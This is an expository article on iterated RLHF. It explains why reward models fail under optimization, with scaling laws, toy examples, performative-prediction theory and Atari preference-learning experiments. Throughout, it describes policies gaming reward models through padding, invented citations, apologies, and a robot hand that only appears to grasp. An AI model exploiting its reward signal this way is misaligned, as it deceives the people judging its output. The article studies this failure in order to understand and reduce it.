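# Retraining the Reward Model on Policy Samples: What Iterated RLHF Shows About Why Reward Models Fail

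## Why reward models fail under optimization, and what retraining can show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of their output. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The best-known weakness of RLHF is that the score can keep rising while the responses get worse. A common remedy is to collect new comparisons of the latest responses, retrain the reward model, and train the language model again. How well this works depends on what kind of error the reward model was making, so retraining also tests competing explanations for the failure.

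### The training loop

RLHF starts from a language model that developers have trained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned on example responses that people wrote. This model is called the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) policy. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

The next step is to gather comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, and the dataset stores the prompt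 with the preferred and rejected answers.

A reward model turns many such records into a score. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a head that produces one number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons since 1952, links these numbers to choices. It gives the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as

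$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted chance that a labeler prefers one response to another is 50 percent if their scores are equal, 73 percent if the first scores one point higher, and 95 percent if it scores three points higher. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labeled pairs, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response, and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

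This loss depends only on score differences, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change it. More importantly, a kind of response that appears in no pair contributes nothing to the loss, so its score depends on what the model has fitted to other responses. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of text features, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the feature differences between winners and losers. If longer responses won most of the pairs, length gets a positive weight, and a response ten times longer than any in the data gets a very high score even though no labeler has seen one like it.

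The policy then trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. The second term is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\tau$ sets the price of moving. For a given prompt the best policy under this objective has a closed form: it multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$ and rescales. With $\tau$ at 1, a response that the reward model overrates by one point becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be. With $\tau$ at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Policy training thus magnifies small errors in the reward model, and it magnifies most the errors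 that favor a response.

Offline RLHF collects labels only once. Iterated, or online, RLHF repeatedly samples from the current policy, labels the samples, retrains the reward model, and trains the policy. Each pass through these steps is called a round.

### Measuring the failure with a gold reward

Checking whether a policy has really improved requires a standard other than the reward model it was trained on. Human judgment is the obvious choice, but it is expensive, and plotting the curves of interest takes many measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the project behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of policy responses, always marking the higher-scoring response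 as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both those models and the gold model. Most later measurements of overoptimization, including those in iterated RLHF, use some version of this design.

The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Further training that raises the reward model's score while the gold reward stalls or falls is overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

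$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. (They also extended the formula to $k$ rounds of retraining, on simplifying assumptions.) Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The KL penalty did less than its popularity suggests. In their runs it made the gold reward level off earlier, like stopping the training early, and left unchanged how much gold reward a given distance from the start would buy, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to settings.

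In this design, the gold model both writes the labels and grades the result, so the labels can never be wrong. This limitation matters for everything that follows. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and what people intend is a second source of overoptimization, which their setting leaves out.

Why should the gold reward fall at all? Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers several mechanisms. Scott Garrabrant separated four of them in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, worked them out further:

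- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects on its noise.
- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not raise the goal.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the proxy for its own ends.

Regressional error alone has a mild effect. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of score brings, on average, a gold gain of $\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$ points, or half a point if the variances are equal. The expected gold reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so the highest-scoring response is still the one with the highest expected gold reward. Since gold reward does fall in the measured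 curves, Gao and colleagues expected the main cause to be extremal error, in which the policy drifts away from the responses the reward model was trained on and the learned relation weakens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal error to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

A fall in gold reward is compatible with extrapolation but does not establish it, because that inference depends on the noise being well behaved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and discrepancy. It shows that if the discrepancy has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, even without a change of region. Finding out more requires an intervention, such as collecting new labels in the relevant region.

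### Three explanations and their predictions

The most common explanation is off-distribution error, in which the reward model errs on responses unlike its training data, and labels on such responses would correct it. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model that predicts preferences well on the pairs in its dataset is not guaranteed to do so on pairs from the optimized policy, which may favor responses that were rare or absent when the data was labeled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines the reward model's generalization gap as the difference in prediction quality between the two sets of pairs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a small example, a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Such responses are an exploit, meaning a kind of response that the reward model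 scores far above its gold reward. If labelers compare needless apologies with plain answers and prefer the plain answers, the retrained model should stop overrating the apologies.

A shared blind spot is an error that fresh data does not correct. It can come from the labelers, as in an experiment Gao and colleagues recall, where a robotic hand trained on human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball and the people judging it could not tell. Showing the same people more footage would have produced the same mistake. The error can also come from the reward model, when no setting of its parameters expresses the right judgment. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a low-degree polynomial, which fits well as long as the higher-order terms are small and fails once selection reaches values where they are large. They classify this as extremal error, together with the case of too few observations,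 but retraining affects the two cases differently because new data can make up for a shortage of observations but cannot add a missing term to the polynomial.

The third explanation is adversarial dynamics, in which the policy finds a different error each time the reward model is corrected. This doesn't require intent. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their experiments because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate anything, but a blind search for high scores can still find one flaw after another. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) asked explicitly whether iteration resolves overoptimization, postpones it, or keeps it coming back in different forms.

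The explanations lead to different expectations about what happens once developers have retrained the reward model on samples from the current policy.

| | Old exploit's score | Peak gold reward per round | Reward model accuracy on fresh policy samples | New exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-distribution error | Falls to about its gold reward and stays there | Rises, in shrinking steps | Poor before retraining, good after it; the drop within a round gets smaller | Appear at first, then become rarer and milder |
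| Shared blind spot in the labelers | Stays high | Stalls below what is attainable | Good against the labels, poor against the gold reward | Few, since the old one still pays |
| Shared blind spot in the reward model's capacity | Stays high, or falls while another exploit's score rises | Stalls or swings | Poor on the affected pairs even after retraining | Old exploits return |
| Adversarial dynamics | Falls | Shows no lasting rise | Recovers with each retraining, then drops as far as before | A different one each round, no rarer and no milder |

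Detecting reward model errors that come from the labelers' blind spot requires measuring accuracy against a gold reward from a better judge than the labelers, such as an expert or an automatic check. Accuracy against the labelers' own labels does not reveal these errors. The usual synthetic design cannot detect them because it uses one model as both labeler and grader.

### An example with three answers

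Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a good answer with a true value of 2, a padded answer with a value of 1, and an answer with invented citations with a value of 0. The first reward model, trained on SFT samples in which both bad types were rare, scores these answers 2, 4 and 3. Assume that each round trains the policy until it almost always gives the top-scoring answer and only occasionally the good one, and that the developers keep all earlier labels when they retrain the reward model.

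In round 1 the policy moves to the padded answer, and the gold reward settles at 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar example with two points, where RLHF lowers the rate of truly acceptable output even though the reward looked predictive in training.

In the first case, the labeler is careful. The samples for round 2 are mostly padded answers, with a few good ones. The labeler prefers the good ones, and the retrained reward model gives padded answers a score of 1. No pair contained invented citations, so answers with them still score 3, now the highest of the three kinds of answer. The policy starts inventing citations, and the gold reward drops to 0. Retraining has removed the padding exploit but made the result worse. In round 3 the labeler sees invented citations and marks them down. The scores become 2 for good answers, 1 for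 padded answers and 0 for invented citations, and the policy gives good answers from then on.

If we replace the careful labeler with one who never checks citations and mistakes invented ones for solid sourcing, round 2 goes exactly as before, because its pairs concern only padding. In round 3, this labeler prefers the answer with invented citations to the good one, so the score of 3 stands. The reward model agrees perfectly with its labels, but the gold reward stays at 0 no matter how many more rounds are run.

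The capacity case uses the careful labeler again, but the reward model has only one adjustable weight, $w$, which both bad types share. The result depends heavily on how they share it. In one example, padding scores $4w$, invented citations score $3w$, the good answer scores a fixed 2, and the first model has $w = 1$. Labels against padding then lower $w$ to, say, one quarter, which puts both bad types below the good answer. The limited model reaches this point one round earlier than the flexible one because correcting one error also corrects the other.

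The shared weight becomes a blind spot when correcting the two types requires moving it in opposite directions. Let $w$ be a weight on length. Padded answers are longer than usual and score $3.5 + w/2$, while answers with invented citations are shorter and score $3.5 - w/2$. At $w = 1$ these scores are again 4 and 3. Lowering the score for padding to 1 requires $w = -5$, which raises the score for invented citations to 6. The two scores always add up to 7, so at least one of them is 3.5 or more, and the good answer, which scores 2, can never rank first. After round 3 the reward model has labels against both types, and the best compromise is $w = 0$, where both score 3.5. The policy then divides its answers between them, for an average gold reward of 0.5. If the developers had kept only the newest labels, the policy would alternate between padding and invented citations forever.

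| Gold reward at the end of | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful labeler, flexible reward model | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Labeler who never checks citations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful labeler, one weight with opposite effects | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The three records are identical through the first two rounds. Adversarial dynamics would also start this way, but they cannot continue with only three answers because the bad ones run out. In real text, the number of bad answers may be very large. Off-distribution error and adversarial dynamics therefore differ mainly in whether the remaining exploits become rarer as labels accumulate, and only a run of several rounds can show whether they do.

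The same reward model also needs fewer rounds of retraining when each round optimizes more gently. Suppose that the starting policy gives the three answers equally often and that $\tau$ is 1. The closed form above then yields 9 percent good answers, 67 percent padded answers and 24 percent answers with invented citations. The average score rises from 3 to about 3.6 while the average gold reward falls from 1 to about 0.85, which is modest overoptimization. Because the next sample contains all three types, a careful labeler can correct both errors in one retraining.

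### Why the simple reading of the test is too quick

We cannot infer that the reward model's error was off-distribution just because retraining helps, or that it was something else just because a new exploit appears.

Distribution shift alone can produce a new exploit, as in round 2 of the careful labeler. Fresh labels cover the responses the policy gave when the developers sampled from it, but further training can move the policy away from those responses within the same round. Wolf and colleagues observed this in a simulation with a synthetic gold reward, where they compared the distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold scores during training. In all four rounds, the mismatch shrank until the policy's output resembled the latest labeled samples, then grew again at higher KL divergence. It grew fastest in the first round. An exploit that appears late in a round is therefore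 evidence of adversarial dynamics only if later rounds produce others just as bad.

The opposite inference fails because retraining adds data as well as changing where the labels are collected, and more data help wherever they come from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all between samples from one fixed reference policy. They then measured the peak gold reward from selecting each reward model's top-scoring response among up to 8,192 candidates. The peak rose steadily with the number of comparisons $M$, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ (plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well). On that curve, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons yields about a quarter of the gain between 600 and 300,000. A team that labels 1,000 pairs per round and pools them over four rounds could therefore expect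 some improvement even without sampling from a newer policy.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, but that the gains shrink each round. Both off-distribution error and a curve like $\sqrt{\log M}$ predict shrinking gains, so this pattern does not distinguish the two explanations. Extra passes over old labels explain little of the improvement. When Gao and colleagues ran four passes over the same comparisons, the gold score did not change, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

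Many pipelines also reset the policy to the SFT policy at the start of each round, which discards any bad behavior it had learned. In the runs of Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized in the second round and never recovered; their average gold reward did not get above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that were reset did far better. Someone who looked at only one kind of run might misjudge the effect of retraining, either by blaming the reward model for damage carried over in the policy or by crediting the new labels with an improvement that came partly from the reset.

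A reward model that is too simple for its task can't fit every response well, so its best fit depends on which responses dominate the training data. Shifting the data toward the current policy's responses can therefore improve the scores on those responses, even though the model is still too simple. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by reweighting old labels instead of collecting new ones.

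The test needs an equal-data control. Two groups of runs start from the same labels and the same policy. One group receives new labels on samples from the current policy, and the other receives the same number of new labels on samples from the old policy, from the same labelers and for the same prompts. Using the same prompts keeps volume separate from variety. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so their gain from volume includes a gain from variety. Both groups then retrain the reward model from the same checkpoint, start the policy from the same point, and compare gold reward at equal KL divergence and at the peak. Any advantage for the first group comes from labeling the current policy's samples. Some runs by Wolf and colleagues partly provide this control, because they trained each reward model only on the newest batch, so the number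 of labels never grew. These runs clearly improved on the first round but fell short of the runs that pooled all batches, which suggests that the source of the samples and the number of labels both matter.

The control also needs to run for enough rounds. In the three-answer example with the careful labeler, extra labels on SFT samples would hardly ever include a padded answer, so the padded answer's score would stay at 4 and the gold reward at 1 in every round. The control would therefore be ahead of the runs with fresh policy samples after two rounds, with a gold reward of 1 against 0, but behind after three, with 1 against 2.

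## How much repeated retraining should help in theory

An equal-data control measures how much a team gains by labeling the current policy's samples. To judge whether that gain is large, the team needs a predicted gain to compare it with. The curve fitted to a single round can provide that prediction if it extends to several rounds. A separate body of theory, about models that change the data they later learn from, covers whether repeated retraining converges and to what.

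### Splitting one long run into k short ones

The law that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning is $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Suppose that developers cover the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each. If every round behaves like a new short run, it earns

$$R(d/k) = \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = \frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k\big),$$

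and $k$ of them together earn

$$R_k(d) = d\,\big(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k\big).$$

This matches the formula Gao and colleagues give for iterated RLHF. Retraining adds $\beta d \log k$ compared with one uninterrupted run over the same distance.

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 10$ (a KL divergence of 100 nats), a single round ends with a gold reward of about 0.8. The gold reward peaks at 1.8, when $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \approx 4.5$, and then falls for more than half of the total distance. If the same distance is split into four rounds of 2.5, each round stops before the peak and adds about 1.6, for a total of 6.3.

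In this calculation, the reward model is no more robust in the fourth round than in the first. Since $\beta$ stays the same, any round that continued past 4.5 would overoptimize just as the first did. The whole gain comes from replacing the reward model before that happens. Gold reward can therefore climb steadily even though the drop within a long round never shrinks. A drop that doesn't shrink would otherwise suggest adversarial dynamics.

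The formula also implies that equal rounds produce equal gains, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports shrinking gains. The formula does give diminishing returns when developers divide a fixed total distance into more rounds. In the example, going from one round to two adds 2.8 points, from two to three adds 1.6, and from three to four adds 1.2, while each extra round requires another batch of labels.

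### Why regressional error remains

The new term, $\beta d \log k$, contains $\beta$ but not $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues conclude that iteration does not affect the errors that $\alpha$ captures, including regressional error, the selection of noise along with quality. They reason that the reward model's score grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so the gap between its slope and $\alpha$ indicates how much of the optimization goes into noise. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal error.

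In the earlier case of equal variances, each extra point of score brings half a point of gold reward. If developers replace the reward model with one trained on an equally large new batch, the new model has different noise of the same size, so selecting on its scores still brings only half a point of gold reward per point. Pooling the batches can help. If four times as many labels cut the noise variance to a quarter, each point of score brings 0.8 points of gold reward. But extra labels on the old policy's samples could provide this benefit too.

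The derivation implies that retraining reduces extremal error and leaves regressional error alone, but this would be hard to confirm from the curves alone. Because $R_k(d)$ equals $d\,[(\alpha + \beta \log k) - \beta \log d]$, it has the same shape as the one-round law with a larger $\alpha$. Someone who fitted the one-round law to the endpoints of many four-round runs in the example would find $\alpha = 1.55$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and might conclude that retraining had reduced regressional error instead.

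### The two assumptions

Gao and colleagues state two simplifying assumptions: $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds, and the distances covered in successive rounds add up.

The formula assumes constant coefficients, which could make its predictions for later rounds too low or too high. Pooling labels should make later rounds better than predicted, but a policy that is already good has less to gain. When policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters were trained against the same reward model, the larger one started higher and improved less before its peak, although both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If a policy improved by earlier rounds behaves like the larger policy, later rounds will improve it less than the first did.

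The assumption that distances add up rests on single runs without a KL penalty, where KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, the distance, therefore grew in proportion to the steps. That fits a policy that keeps moving in one direction, but retraining the reward model may change that direction. Since KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, the distances covered by rounds at right angles combine by the Pythagorean theorem. Four rounds of 2.5 in mutually perpendicular directions end at a distance of 5 from the start, rather than the 10 that simple addition gives. A round that undoes an earlier exploit may bring the policy closer to where it began.

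Both assumptions fail when each round restarts from the SFT policy. The final policy has then moved only the last round's distance, under a single reward model, and its gold reward is $d(\alpha_k - \beta_k \log d)$, where $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are that round's coefficients. If the coefficients were the same in every round, all four rounds in the example would end at 0.8. Any improvement must therefore come from better coefficients, which the first assumption rules out. To reach 6.3 at a distance of 10 with $\alpha$ still at 1, $\beta$ would have to fall from 0.4 to about 0.16. The four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues did best with restarts, so its main results show how the reward model changed and do not test the $\log k$ formula.

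### Where the formula breaks down

In the formula, the reward keeps growing with $k$. Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, because the fitted law should fail below some minimum distance, which they leave for further research. The law has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it predicts impossibly large gains per unit of distance for very short runs. Once a round covers a distance of less than 1, $\log(d/k)$ becomes negative, and the term for the loss from drifting away becomes a gain.

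They also tried the form $d(\alpha - \beta \log(1+d))$, whose slope at $d = 0$ is $\alpha$, but rejected it because it extrapolated much worse. The table applies the same derivation to both forms to show how much the result depends on this choice. It uses $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 10$ for both, although a real fit would give each form its own coefficients.

| Number of rounds | Distance per round | Gold reward, fitted law | Gold reward, finite-slope form |
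|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 28.4 | 10.0 |

For any law with a finite slope at the start, the total approaches that slope times $d$ as the number of rounds grows. Retraining can therefore deliver at most the return on the first small step, repeated over the whole distance. The fits are least informative about this part of the curve. Gao and colleagues checked their law by fitting it at low KL divergence and extrapolating to higher values, whereas a calculation with many rounds extrapolates toward zero. It is reasonable to expect a moderate gain from a few rounds, but the formula gives no reliable estimate of what near-continuous retraining would achieve.

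### Retraining as performative prediction

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020 as a framework for models whose deployment changes the data later used to evaluate them. An election forecast, for example, can affect turnout and so the result it was meant to predict. Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF fits this description. The policy trained against a reward model with parameters $\phi$ produces responses, and labels on those responses form a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ on which the next reward model trains. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) also makes this connection in its game-theoretic analysis of the loop.

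Let $\ell(z;\phi)$ be the reward model's loss on a labeled pair $z$. Its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}\,\ell(z;\phi).$$

A reward model is performatively optimal if it minimizes this risk. It is performatively stable if

$$\phi_{\mathrm{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\phi).$$

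A reward model $\phi_{\mathrm{PS}}$ is stable if no other reward model would better fit the data that $\phi_{\mathrm{PS}}$ produced. Optimality accounts for the different data that another reward model would have produced. Retraining on the latest samples ignores this effect of the reward model on the data, so if it converges, it converges to a stable point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains stability intuitively as meaning that the data a predictor induces cannot refute its optimality.

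Neither definition includes the gold reward. The loss measures how well the reward model predicts labels, so a reward model could have a low performative risk merely because it leads the policy to produce pairs with an obvious winner.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth: its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the data or the parameters.
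- The loss is strongly convex: it curves upward by at least $\gamma$ in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum.
- The data respond to the model in a limited way: the earth mover's distance between $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\phi')$ is at most $\varepsilon\,\lVert\phi - \phi'\rVert$, with $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$, which is less than 1.

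Convergence does not guarantee a good model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case where the only stable point is the worst model available. In a one-dimensional version, the model is a number $\theta$, deploying it produces data at $z = \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $-L\theta z + \gamma\theta^2/2$. With $L = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, all three conditions hold. Retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8 each time, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on toward 0. Its performative risk is $-0.3\,\theta^2$, which rises from $-0.3$ at the start to $-0.19$ after one retraining and to 0, its highest possible value, at the stable point. Each retraining lowers the loss on the current data, but the new model then changes the data and ends up with a higher loss than the model it replaced.

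The example is artificial and has no labelers or responses in it, but it shows that convergence alone does not guarantee that a loop is improving. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions a related result for models that predict the outcome distribution itself. Most such settings have fixed points at which predictions are perfect, yet the score at such a point can be arbitrarily bad.

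### Whether RLHF meets the conditions

Wolf and colleagues argue that the map from reward model to data generally violates the sensitivity condition, because it includes training a policy with PPO, and a small change in the reward model can change the best policy a great deal. They conclude that the theorem does not guarantee convergence at the usual rate. They make this argument briefly and do not measure $\varepsilon$.

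*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a result that supports the argument in the case where a policy maximizes reward without any penalty. If several responses tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make one of them the unique best. A policy that had spread its probability evenly over ten tied responses would then move the other nine tenths to that response. Near-ties should be common in language, where a question often has many acceptable answers.

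However, Xu also proves that entropy regularization, which rewards the policy for staying random, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. A KL penalty has a similar effect. Suppose the starting policy gives two responses equally often, and the reward model scores one a thousandth of a point higher than the other. With the penalty weight $\tau$ at 1, the best policy gives the favored response 50.02 percent of the time. With $\tau$ at 0.0001, the setting that Wolf and colleagues used, it gives that response 99.995 percent of the time. A penalized policy can therefore have a finite sensitivity, but with so small a penalty the bound is far too large for the theorem to apply. Actual PPO runs also stop well short of the best policy, which should make them less sensitive than these figures suggest.

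Strong convexity fails as well, because the Bradley-Terry loss determines neither the overall level of the scores nor the score of an unlabeled response. In a neural network, different weights can also produce identical scores. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses part of this by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. Unlabeled responses remain a problem because they leave the loss with many minima, and which one training finds depends on the starting checkpoint.

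These failures do not imply that the loop diverges. The three conditions are sufficient, and Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows convergence in some cases where the model's influence on the data is arbitrarily strong. He assumes that the average outcome for an input is $a f^* + b h$, where $f^*$ is a signal independent of the model, $h$ is the deployed model's prediction, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two. Retraining with squared loss and a penalty of size $\delta$ on large predictions gives

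$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges from any starting point if and only if $|b| < 1 + \delta$.

In RLHF, $b$ is zero if the reward model affects only which pairs the labelers see, not how they judge a given pair. Hardt proves that changing how often each input appears does not change the best prediction for it, as long as every input keeps some chance of appearing. The same reasoning applies to the Bradley-Terry loss when the labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent any scores, the first round would therefore produce the labelers' true scores, and a second round would change nothing.

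A second round can be needed only if training departs from this ideal. Real batches are finite, so a response with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly be missing from a thousand comparisons, and the resulting error is off-distribution. Real reward models have limited capacity, so their best fit depends on which responses dominate the data. Unlike these two problems, a labeler's blind spot is present even in the ideal case, because the scores converge to the labelers' judgment, including its mistakes. This remains true if labelers grow to like whatever style the policy produces, which would make $b$ positive. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, retraining without a penalty diverges, but with $\delta = 2$ it converges to $f^*$. If the labelers consistently mistake invented citations for good sourcing, that mistake is part of $f^*$.

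### What settling and failing to settle say about the error

A loop can settle on a wrong reward model even when no blind spot is involved. Optimization leads the policy to produce responses that the reward model overrates, which lets labelers correct them, but it also leads the policy away from responses that the reward model underrates. Suppose the three-answer prompt also has an excellent fourth answer with a true value of 5, which the reward model scores at 1. After the careful labeler has corrected the padded answers and the invented citations, the policy gives good answers, which score 2, and never tries the excellent one. New labels confirm the existing scores, so retraining changes nothing and the gold reward stays at 2, even though a single comparison with the excellent answer would reveal the error.

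With the labeler who never checks citations, the loop looks just as settled, but the gold reward is 0. Distinguishing the two loops requires labels on responses that the current policy didn't produce, and a better judge for the ones it did.

Failure to settle is equally ambiguous. If two answers are equally good, small differences between successive reward models can make the policy switch between them every round. The responses keep changing while the gold reward stays the same. A harmful cycle can also occur, even with a careful labeler and a reward model that can represent all the right scores. This happens with the original three answers if each round retrains the reward model from the same checkpoint on only the newest batch. In round 2, labels against padding correct the padded answer's score, and the policy switches to invented citations. In round 3, the batch contains invented citations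 and good answers but no padding, so the score for padded answers returns to 4. The policy goes back to padding, and the gold reward alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

This cycle looks the same as the one produced by a reward model with too little capacity trained only on the newest labels. Pooling the batches distinguishes them, because the gold reward then reaches 2 with the flexible model but only 0.5 with the model that has a single length weight. Gentler policy training also ends the flexible model's cycle, because every batch then contains all three kinds of answer.

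## Online and offline feedback in Atari games and early text models

Researchers compared online with offline labels before they applied RLHF to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games without access to the score. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's play, and the team trained a reward model on these choices.

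### Early labels in Pong, 2017

Agent training, labeling and reward model training ran at the same time instead of in separate rounds. The reward model scored a clip by summing the predicted rewards in it.

For the Atari games, labeling began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent. After that, labels came in at a rate roughly proportional to $5/(5+T)$, where $T$ is the number of frames so far in millions, so the rate had halved by 5 million frames and fallen to a tenth of its initial value by 45 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would have enough influence on it.

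For controlled comparisons, Christiano and colleagues replaced the people with a program that always preferred the clip with more points, so the labels could not be wrong, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) report that with 5,500 labels, the agents scored about 20 in Pong, where 21 is the maximum, 20 in Breakout, 13,000 in Q\*bert and 0 in the driving game Enduro. With 3,300 labels, the Pong score was the same and the Q\*bert score fell to 5,000.

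Christiano and colleagues then ran offline tests using about 5,000 labels, all from the start of training. They described the performance as poor, and published learning curves averaged over three runs per game but no table of final scores. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

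Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the agent meeting different situations as it improves, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. In Pong, the missing part was fairly clearly the reward for winning points. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so clips of its play contain many missed balls and very few winning shots. Once the agent could return every ball, it played long rallies unlike anything in the labeled clips, and the reward model had little basis for preferring a winning shot to another return.

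This points to off-distribution error because the setup leaves little room for other explanations. The labeler made no mistakes. The same kind of reward model supported near-perfect play when it received new labels throughout training, so it had enough capacity. The agents trained online also reached a high score instead of moving from one exploit to the next.

### What the Pong result leaves open

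In Pong, training on 3,300 online labels worked better than training on about 5,000 early ones, so the number of labels does not explain the difference. The experiment leaves two other differences uncontrolled. Clips of competent play by any agent, or by a person, might have helped as much as clips of the agent's own play. The online reward model also kept changing, and an agent may abandon a bad habit simply because the reward for it has shifted.

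Ibarz and colleagues provided evidence on the first point in November 2018. They took reward models from successful online runs, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. The reward models had been trained on up to 6,800 labels, collected throughout the online runs and covering everything from early to skilled play. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained online in any of the nine games, and they did much worse in three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

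In those three games, labels on another agent's competent play were not enough, because the new agents found errors that those labels had not corrected. Ibarz and colleagues also saw the score drop temporarily during online training while the predicted reward rose, but they found persistent exploits only with frozen reward models. This fits off-distribution error, but freezing the reward model removes both the new labels and the changes in reward, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

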